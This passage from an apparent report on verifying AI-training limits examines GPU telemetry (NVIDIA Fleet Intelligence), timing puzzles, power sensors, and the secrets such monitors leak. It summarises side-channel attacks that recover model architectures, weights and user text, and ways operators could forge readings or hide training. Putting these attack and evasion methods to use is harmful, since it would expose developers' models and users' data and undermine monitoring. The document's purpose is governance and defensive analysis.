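The closest thing to attested telemetry in wide use is Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for GPU owners. NVIDIA first presented it as optional software that customers would install themselves, and stressed that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" outside the United States, to help combat chip smuggling. (Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs.)

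The service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, so the service's coverage equals under 3% of that year's shipments. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no start date, list of affected chips or penalty for refusing.

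An agent, a small program on the host computer, sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists all nine measurements that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses, along with tensor-core activity, NVLink traffic and total energy. In principle, somebody could run a training detector on this data, but the readings may be too infrequent. In an example from NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent's manual, an outside program collects them once a minute, while the classifier needs them once a second.

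The owner could also still forge the readings, because they have full control of the computer on which the agent runs. The manual lists ordinary commands for stopping the agent, switching off parts of it or withdrawing a machine from the service, which are sensible features in a maintenance tool. NVIDIA would presumably notice if a machine stopped reporting, but a verifier couldn't assume that the readings from a machine still reporting were true.

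The service uses signatures in a separate integrity check, which runs daily or on demand. According to NVIDIA, the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and a company server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Much of the evidence in earlier sections came from the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation. The service can monitor these GPUs but cannot run the integrity check on them.

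| Protection | What Fleet Intelligence provides |
|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant reading path | None described; a program on the owner's computer collects the readings |
| Signed and fresh messages | Signed evidence about firmware, but no described signature by the GPU on its power or utilization readings |
| Verified monitoring software | A check of the GPU's firmware; the agent's code is public, but the owner installs and runs it |

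According to the release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, customers can now also request an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA. The signature stops a customer from editing the report before showing it to an auditor. But if the agent had sent false data, NVIDIA would have signed a report containing it. The notes also list a fixed bug that had listed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, which shows that a chip registry can be wrong even when nobody is cheating.

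The location check estimates where a GPU is from the time messages take to travel between it and NVIDIA's servers, as PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* explains. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the request, the chip can be at most

*d* = 100*t*

kilometres away along the cable. A reply within two milliseconds puts it within 200 kilometres. The owner can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that the chip itself sent it. A slow reply shows very little.

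Voltgrid News reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. They can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, and a well-resourced owner might be able to fake a chip's location. The service also groups machines into "compute zones" by location, but according to the manual, the owner can enter the zone's name, so the label shows only what the owner declares.

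A location check could still support the first premise of the case for monitoring, that the verifier knows about all the chips. If a registered GPU in Singapore starts taking 40 milliseconds longer to reply, an inspector has a reason to visit. But a chip in the right place may be training a model or working for a customer in another country, and Voltgrid News notes that the location check can't show who is using it.

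### Puzzles for an untrusted chip

Monfared and colleagues try to do without trusted hardware. They consider several arrangements, including a secure host computer with an untrusted GPU, but concentrate on the hardest, in which the operator may have altered both. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. A busy GPU should take longer to solve it, even if the operator lies about the GPU's workload.

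They designed four kinds of test.

| Test | What the GPU has to do | Cost in power | Time needed to detect a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try many inputs until one produces a small enough hash | High and continuous | Long |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices on its tensor cores | High | Long |
| Chain of steps | Square a large number repeatedly, each time starting from the last result | Moderate and continuous | Medium |
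| Memory test | Hash random data that should be in its own memory | Short bursts at random times | Short |

The verifier needs to check the answers cheaply. For a matrix puzzle, it can use an old trick called Freivalds' algorithm. If the GPU claims that *AB* = *C*, the verifier picks a random vector *v* and checks whether

*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*

Each round of the check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, instead of multiplying two matrices together. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, five rounds need about 3 billion operations, compared with 2 trillion for the full matrix multiplication. A wrong answer has at most a 50% chance of passing each round, so it has at most about a 3% chance of passing all five.

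The verifier averages the solving time over many rounds. If the GPU's promised rate is at least *λ* puzzles a second, the average must be no more than 1/*λ* seconds. A longer average suggests that something else is using the GPU.

Monfared and colleagues ran the hash search on an NVIDIA T4, an older and much less powerful GPU than those used for large training runs. They then ran it alongside two language models. TinyLlama, which took about 2 GB of memory, delayed the answers moderately, and Qwen2.5-7B, which took about 9 GB, delayed them more.

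The solving times varied a lot even with nothing else running, because the search depends on luck. They followed an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. So the average of *n* puzzles has a relative error of about 1/√*n*, and a verifier would need around 400 puzzles to detect a 10% slowdown with reasonable confidence.

The chain of steps was more predictable. In tests that ran 256 chains at once, the running times clustered tightly and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. Extra processors can't speed up a chain, because each step needs the result of the one before.

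The memory test works differently. The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later asks for a hash of that data mixed with a fresh nonce. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe link. The extra delay is roughly

Δ*T* = *S* / *B*

where *S* is the amount of data and *B* the speed of the link. At 60 GB a second, fetching 40 GB takes two thirds of a second. Reading the same data from the GPU's own memory, at 3,000 GB a second, takes about 13 milliseconds. The challenges came at random within two minutes, so the operator couldn't put the data back just in time.

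A verifier could use this to make training harder as well as to detect it. Filling half the memory of every 80 GB accelerator would double the minimum number needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, from 14 to 28. It would also leave less memory for permitted serving, which operators might resist.

The continuous puzzles have a more obvious drawback, since they take up GPU capacity that could be used for other work. Monfared and colleagues describe the power use and heat from the hash search as considerable. If puzzles took 5% of every GPU's time, a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose the equivalent of 5,000.

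Monfared and colleagues call the results indicators of use and don't claim that the tests resist every kind of cheating. For example, another GPU could compute the answers in place of the busy one. The puzzle can include a calculation whose rounding errors are characteristic of a particular GPU model, which rules out other models but not a second GPU of the same model. Monfared and colleagues accept this limitation in their setting, but a verifier looking for hidden training would have to worry about it, because an operator could use an unregistered spare GPU to compute the answers.

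The larger limitation is that the tests measure only how busy a chip is. The language models that slowed the puzzles on the T4 were doing inference, which a ban on training would allow. Scientific computing or video processing could slow the puzzles too. The tests therefore can't replace a classifier on a chip that the operator admits is in use.

Puzzles suit chips that the operator declares idle. The site in the earlier example reported 1.6 million chip-hours as idle or under repair. Running puzzles for all of those hours at 700 watts per chip would have used about 1.1 million kilowatt-hours, or around $110,000 of electricity at ten cents each. That isn't much for a site of 10,000 accelerators. However, chips that really are under repair can't solve them.

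### Sensors that the verifier owns

The verifier can also avoid relying on the operator's counters by bringing its own sensors, such as the current probes and building meters described in earlier sections. To falsify a current probe's readings, the operator has to physically tamper with the cable or the probe on site.

In exchange, the verifier installs and maintains the sensors. The table assumes a site with 100,000 GPUs, 72 to a rack, and sensors that each fail once in 20 years on average.

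| Sensor | Number needed | Access needed | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe on each GPU | 100,000 | Inside every server | 14 a day |
| Power meter on each rack | About 1,400 | Every rack | One every five days |
| Meter on the building's supply | One, or a few | The incoming cables | One every 20 years or so |

Fourteen failures a day would require several technicians, and every repair is a chance to tamper. The operator also replaces servers and moves cables. Each time, an inspector would have to break a seal, check that the probe is back on the right cable, and seal it again. A building meter is much easier to guard with a seal and a camera, but the verifier must also confirm that no second cable brings in power from elsewhere.

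The sensors need signatures and nonces of their own, since their data travels through the operator's building. They also need secure electronics, though simpler than an accelerator's, and the verifier can choose a design that both sides understand. The operator will want to be sure that a probe records only current. The verifier could bring more sensors than it needs and let the operator pick some at random to take apart.

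Outside sensors and built-in counters are more useful together. The power that a building draws should equal the sum of what its GPUs report plus everything else:

*P* = Σ *P*ᵢ + *P*₀

Here *P* is the meter's reading, *P*ᵢ the power reported by GPU *i*, and *P*₀ the power for cooling, processors and other equipment. If 10,000 GPUs draw 700 watts each but report 350, the meter shows 3.5 megawatts more than the sum of *P*₀ and the reported GPU power. Rahman and Tajdari's smart plug gives some idea of how well this could work on a small scale. They matched the plug's clock to the GPU's readings to within half a second, and the power drawn by the rest of the computer stayed within a 12-watt range during ordinary AI and scientific work.

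The comparison would miss small forgeries. If only 100 of the 10,000 GPUs under-reported their power, the difference would be 35 kilowatts, or half a percent of the total, and a change in the weather could alter the cooling load by more than that.

Replayed readings with the right average would pass a comparison of totals, but a second-by-second comparison with the meter could still expose them, because a recording from last week should not rise and fall with the meter as real readings do. To pass, an operator would have to continuously invent readings that match a live signal from equipment it doesn't control. This comparison would work with GPUs already installed, including those too old for attestation, but none of these studies tested it against forged readings.

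## What the readings give away about models and customers

Accurate, signed readings would be as valuable to a competitor or a spy as to a verifier. Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine counters as privacy-preserving and "content-agnostic" because they show power, temperature and memory use but no weights, training data or code. This avoids many of the legal and ethical objections that cloud customers would have to an inspector reading their code and data.

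But the counters could still expose secrets. The classifier infers whether a GPU is training from physical measurements that don't record this directly, and people can infer other things the same way. Rahman and Tajdari argue for the privacy claim but don't report a test of how much else someone could infer.

Suppose a developer's 20,000 accelerators run near full power for 60 days, and then most of them switch to a load that peaks every afternoon. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, they would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in that time. A competitor who saw the readings would know roughly how large the training run was, when it ended and how quickly customers took up the new model.

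At least six things could leak:

- the model's size and architecture (the arrangement of its layers)
- the schedule and progress of training
- the weights
- users' text
- the volume of customers' requests
- the existence and timing of government work

Anyone with a few weeks of readings could estimate the training schedule and the volume of requests. Model weights and users' text are much harder to recover, and whether a monitor exposes them depends on its sensor.

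### Architecture

Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, 2022). They took 47,000 readings a second while the GPU ran inference on networks they treated as unknown. Each kind of operation changed the current differently, and a program trained on these patterns labelled the operations with 96.8% accuracy. It recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks.

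The signal depended on the type of operation and the input size, but not on the numbers the GPU was multiplying, so the attack exposed a network's structure but not its weights or its users' data.

That attack required access to the cable. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recovered architectures from a GPU's radio emissions, using equipment that fits in a 20-litre backpack. On five consumer GPUs, one metre away, they identified layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings, such as their width, with 94.0%. In tests on one of those GPUs, accuracy for layers was about 87% at five metres but fell to 42% at seven. A concrete wall made little difference to accuracy. When they trained four of the recovered architectures from scratch, each came within one percentage point of the original on a standard image test.

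Both teams recorded one GPU at a time, running networks far smaller than today's leading models. Xiao and colleagues leave language models that run on several GPUs to future work. Their method also struggles with kinds of layer it hasn't learned, and a developer may most want to hide a new kind of layer.

Software counters can also expose a model. In older attacks, such as one that Wei and colleagues published in 2020, a malicious program typically ran on the same hardware as the victim's program. A verifier's monitoring program would also run on the operator's machine, but with permission. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave, the research software for checking claims about a model's size, uses 24 detailed counters to identify families of inference work with 87 to 93% accuracy.

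In the Supercloud challenge, classifiers given about nine readings a second usually identified the kind of network a job was training. Their scores were probably inflated, and modern language models may be harder to tell apart because they resemble one another more closely. Still, the result is evidence that coarse readings from slower counters can reveal something about a model's design.

A single memory reading from each GPU gives an upper limit on a model's size. If 64 GPUs train one model together and each reports 70 GB in use, the model can have at most about 280 billion parameters at the usual 16 bytes per parameter.

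### Weights

Weights are the most valuable secret, and the evidence that anyone could recover them from a monitor is weak. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. They held a probe directly over the exposed chip, chose the network's inputs, and needed between 100,000 and 300,000 recordings on average (the paper gives both figures). A 70-billion-parameter model has about 240 million times as many weights as they recovered.

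Horvath and colleagues also tried to recover weights from a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on a desktop GPU, using an antenna one metre away behind glass. They made the attack easier by assuming that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and needed only the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one part of the model, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They conclude that weights leak at this distance, but that exploiting the leak is "not yet practical".

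An attacker can't separate the effect of one weight in a language model from those of its neighbours by choosing convenient inputs, because the model converts every token into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer.

A company that adapts an open model with LoRA has fewer weights to protect, since anyone can download the rest. The two thin matrices in the opening example would still have about 131,000 weights, over 450 times as many as Horvath and colleagues recovered from the Jetson.

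The antenna gave clearer information about how the model was being used. Each new token produced a distinct pulse, so counting the pulses gave the number of tokens in an answer, and larger batches took visibly longer. An operator might care more about leaking token counts than about leaking a few weights, because the counts show how much business a service is doing.

### Users' text

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts that process each token depend on the text. Each of the 24 layers in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, uses four of 32 experts per token, so each layer has 35,960 possible combinations. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) asked whether someone who knew only which experts were used could work out the text.

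They estimated that the choices for one token carry at most 206 bits of information. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so picking out one of them takes only

log₂ 201,088 ≈ 17.6 bits

The choices could therefore carry many times the information needed to identify a token, although much of it is redundant because the layers' choices are related. A program that decoded each token separately got 63.1% right. One that processed 32 tokens together got 91.2% right on text it wasn't trained on. Web text can contain passwords and other private data, so recovering it would be a serious leak.

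Nuriyev and Kulp started with a complete record of the experts chosen in all 24 layers, rather than inferring it from power or any other measured signal. They didn't test longer passages or a different model. Adding errors to the record made the decoding worse but didn't stop it. They cite a 2025 attack by Ding and colleagues that inferred the chosen experts from GPU performance counters, so such inference is possible in at least one setting. No study described here has done it with a monitor proposed for verification.

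Timing suggests which monitors might be able to detect a model's choice of experts. At 20 milliseconds per token, DeepSeek R1 spends about a third of a millisecond on each of its 58 layers with experts. A counter read once a second would average about 2,900 of these choices for a single conversation, and a server usually handles many conversations at once. A probe that measures electrical current 38,000 times a second would get about 13 readings per layer.

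A fast probe alone couldn't recover the text, because it measures the whole GPU's current and can't separate one user's tokens from another's. But operators often place experts on different GPUs. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that an attacker might then only need to know which GPU was active at each moment, and a verifier with a probe on every GPU would have that kind of information. On a busy public service, nearly all the GPUs would be active for almost every layer. A lightly used server, such as one reserved for a government department, might be more exposed.

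### Comparing the monitors

By a rough calculation, slow counters can reveal little about a model's weights. If each of the nine counters gives ten useful bits a second, one GPU produces 90 bits a second. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each total 1.12 × 10^12 bits, which would take almost 400 years to send at that rate. Pooling a thousand GPUs would shorten this to about five months, but only if the readings contained nothing except weights.

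Malicious software inside the data centre could leak short secrets by raising and lowering a GPU's power, even though the channel is slow. At 90 bits a second, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about three seconds. The operator would have to guard against this whenever a monitor sends detailed readings to an outsider.

The table compares three of the proposed monitors.

| Possible leak | Counters read once a second | Current probe on each GPU | Building meter |
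|---|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Shown for kinds of network, at nine readings a second | Shown with a similar sensor on single GPUs | Perhaps the rough size of a job |
| Training schedule | Easy to infer | Easy to infer | Plausible for large runs |
| Weights | Far too slow | Not shown | Implausible |
| Users' text | Implausible | Plausible only if somebody can infer the experts | Implausible |
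| Volume of requests | Plausible | Plausible, since an antenna showed token counts | Plausible |

The building-meter column is based on reasoning, because none of these studies tested what such a meter reveals. The server that Vercellino and colleagues measured drew more power as requests increased, up to a point. This relationship would be less clear at a site with thousands of servers, but a competitor could still track growth from month to month.

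Readings from government computing are sensitive even if nobody can identify the work being done. If an intelligence agency's racks went from idle to full power on the night of a foreign crisis, a rival state would learn something from the building's power meter alone. O'Gara and colleagues warn that computing hardware is already a major target for espionage, and that monitoring could add vulnerabilities to the most secret systems.

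They also warn that leaks could speed up the race that an agreement was meant to slow. A developer who learned about a competitor's breakthrough could copy it. Even the fear of leaks might push developers to work faster to stay ahead of whatever their competitors find out.

### Resolution against secrecy

A verifier trying to catch disguised training has good reason to ask for faster readings. Diluted LoRA often evaded Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second classifier but rarely evaded Gargiulo and Kulp's probe with the added rule, because a once-a-second reading averages away a brief optimizer update.

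The probe's speed creates the privacy problem. The lowest rate Gargiulo and Kulp tested was 38,000 readings a second. Maia and colleagues recovered network architectures at 47,000 readings a second, and Xiao and colleagues did so after reducing their signal to 10,000. The three teams used different sensors and GPUs, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a probe fast enough for the published detector may also be fast enough to reveal a network's layers.

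An intermediate sampling rate may be useful. Gargiulo and Kulp found that inference and the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 cycles a second, which a probe could capture with about 400 readings a second. Maia and colleagues thought that even a rate just below 47,000 readings a second would make short operations hard to see. A verifier could therefore fit the probe with a filter that removes signals above 200 cycles a second before the data leaves the sensor.

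Such a filter would protect serving better than training. At 400 readings a second, each reading covers 2.5 milliseconds, or about seven of DeepSeek R1's layers during decode, so the layers blur together. But a one-second training step on a 40-layer model spends about eight milliseconds on each layer in the forward pass and twice that in the backward pass, so somebody might still be able to count the layers. This matters little under a complete ban, because an honest operator isn't training anything. If the rule permits some training, the readings could reveal how many layers the permitted models have.

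Researchers could test this with existing data, because Gargiulo and Kulp published all 1,610 of their recordings, including ten of ordinary inference for each of 17 models. They could train a classifier to identify the model instead of the activity, where a random guess would be right about 6% of the time. Repeating the test at lower and lower sampling rates would show whether identifying the model becomes impossible before detecting training does. The results would apply only to one GPU and to open models.

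Defences against spying also conflict with verification. Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy inference alongside the real work to mask the GPU's emissions, and Nuriyev and Kulp suggest dummy computation to hide which experts are active. Both resemble the decoy inference that an operator might use to disguise training. An operator who added decoys could truthfully say that they protect customers, and the verifier would have to decide whether the decoys also hid prohibited training.

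Shielding avoids this conflict. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to prevent the leak from being picked up at a distance, and a probe on the cable inside would still work. The metal enclosures that Scher and Thiergart suggested to block hidden radios might protect secrets as well. They would also reduce the risk from visiting inspectors, who could carry a receiver in a bag even if the agreed monitor recorded nothing sensitive.

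### Sending only a verdict

Another remedy is to run the detector on or beside the chip and send the verifier only its verdict. With the figures above, half a minute of readings from one GPU comes to 2,700 bits, while a verdict of "training" or "not training" is one bit. Under a complete ban on training, an honest operator's verdicts would nearly all be "not training", so the verifier would learn almost nothing beyond the operator's compliance.

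If the rule permits some training, a series of verdicts would still show when that training started, stopped and restarted. The chip could instead report one total for the quarter, but the verifier would then learn of a violation later.

A verifier who receives only verdicts also lacks the raw readings needed to examine a false alarm, or to recheck old data when somebody discovers a new way to disguise training. The operator would have the detector inside its own building, where its engineers might extract a copy and practise evading it.

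O'Gara and colleagues also ask how much access the secure processor would need. Performance counters might be enough to classify a workload, or the processor might need to read the GPU's memory, which holds the weights and users' text. Giving the processor more access would increase what a flaw in it could expose.

They also suggest having chips block prohibited work, which would reduce the need for reporting. Current detectors aren't accurate enough for this. A 3% false-alarm rate would interrupt permitted work on each GPU about 86 times a day.

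### Deleting the readings or leaving them with the operator

A verifier could promise to delete raw readings after, say, 90 days. Deletion would limit the damage if somebody later broke into the verifier's computers. It wouldn't protect against a verifier who copies the data on arrival, and nobody can prove that no copy exists.

Keeping every reading from fast probes would be impractical anyway. A site with 100,000 GPUs would produce about 660 TB a day at 38,000 two-byte readings a second per GPU, and about 170,000 TB a day at ten million. The sensors would have to reduce the data on the spot and discard the rest.

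Slow counters produce much less data, about 3 MB per GPU per day at four bytes a reading, so the operator could store the readings. A system modeled on the taps described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* could send the verifier only a signed hash of each day's readings. The verifier could later demand the readings behind a few randomly chosen hashes. If the operator had changed those readings, they would no longer match the hashes.

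Checking a small sample of readings works best against large runs. A prohibited run on 800 chips for a year takes 292,000 chip-days. If the verifier opened the readings for one chip-day in 10,000, it would expect to see about 29 from the run, while 99.99% of all readings would stay with the operator. A small fine-tuning job that took ten chip-days would almost certainly be missed.

### Shared facilities and cryptographic proofs

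Two states could also keep the raw readings in a jointly controlled room inside the data centre. Computers in the room would run the detector, and only an agreed answer would leave. People from both states could watch the entrance and check outgoing messages. Checking the messages would be easy if the only one permitted was a daily yes or no.

The room keeps the readings out of the rival state's offices, but both sides still have to trust the computers in it. Each would worry that the other had tampered with the hardware, or that an inspector would remember what he saw. The inspectors might therefore have to live on site, as Scher and Thiergart suggested for inspectors who read code.

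A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need for the room. It lets one party show that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without showing the data. The chip would sign a hash *H*(*x*) of its readings *x*, and the operator would prove that it knows readings with that hash for which

*s*(*x*) ≤ *τ*

that is, readings whose score doesn't exceed the detector's threshold. The verifier would learn that the detector raised no flag, and nothing else about the readings.

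A site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 3,300 proofs a second to cover every half-minute window, and making a proof usually takes far more computing than the calculation itself. A random forest is a small calculation by AI standards, which should make proving it easier, and proving only randomly chosen windows would reduce the number of proofs. In the simplest version, the operator needs a copy of the detector, so the method suits only detectors that can withstand an opponent who has studied them. The proof doesn't show whether the readings were true before the chip signed them. None of the detector studies has tried such a proof.

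### Rival states, vendors and existing suppliers

These remedies limit what leaves the data centre, but a monitor could also abuse the access it has. A government that monitored every large AI site would know which companies were growing and which had started a major project. It could use this information to favour some companies, or to watch people whose work it disliked. The monitoring agency would also be an attractive target for hackers, even if its staff behaved well.

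O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. It gave government agencies a built-in way to listen to encrypted calls once they had established their authority. Worries about privacy and technical flaws kept it from wide use. Telemetry reveals much less than a phone call does, but a proposal to put government monitoring into chips would probably meet similar opposition.

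Vendors have their own reasons to monitor customers. O'Gara and colleagues note that NVIDIA could use monitoring to find customers who train AI on cheaper gaming cards, which its terms of service prohibit. A vendor that knew how busy a customer's chips were could also guess when that customer would need more and set its prices accordingly. A cloud company that develops its own models would learn about its competitors' training runs.

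One counterargument is that AI companies already share a lot of telemetry. Cloud providers measure their customers' power and network use for billing, the electricity company meters the building, and some GPU owners send readings to NVIDIA through Fleet Intelligence. If a developer already lets its cloud provider see when it trains and on how many chips, giving a regulator the same information may reduce the developer's privacy only slightly.

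The reply is fairly persuasive when coarse readings go to a domestic regulator, but weaker when they go to a rival state. A customer can sue a supplier that misuses its data, or move to another, but has no such remedy against a foreign government. Developers who own their data centres may also share less data than those who rent. A current probe taking thousands of readings a second would collect far more detail than a billing system or Fleet Intelligence does now.

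O'Gara and colleagues propose several limits on the monitors. Monitoring would apply only to the most powerful AI chips, operators would know exactly what data they were sharing, and chips would reject any update to the monitoring system unless several countries had approved it. The approval requirement would stop one government from quietly adding a more intrusive sensor or program. It would also delay fixes to the detector after someone found a new way to disguise training, since the country hiding a training run might be one of the countries that had to approve them.
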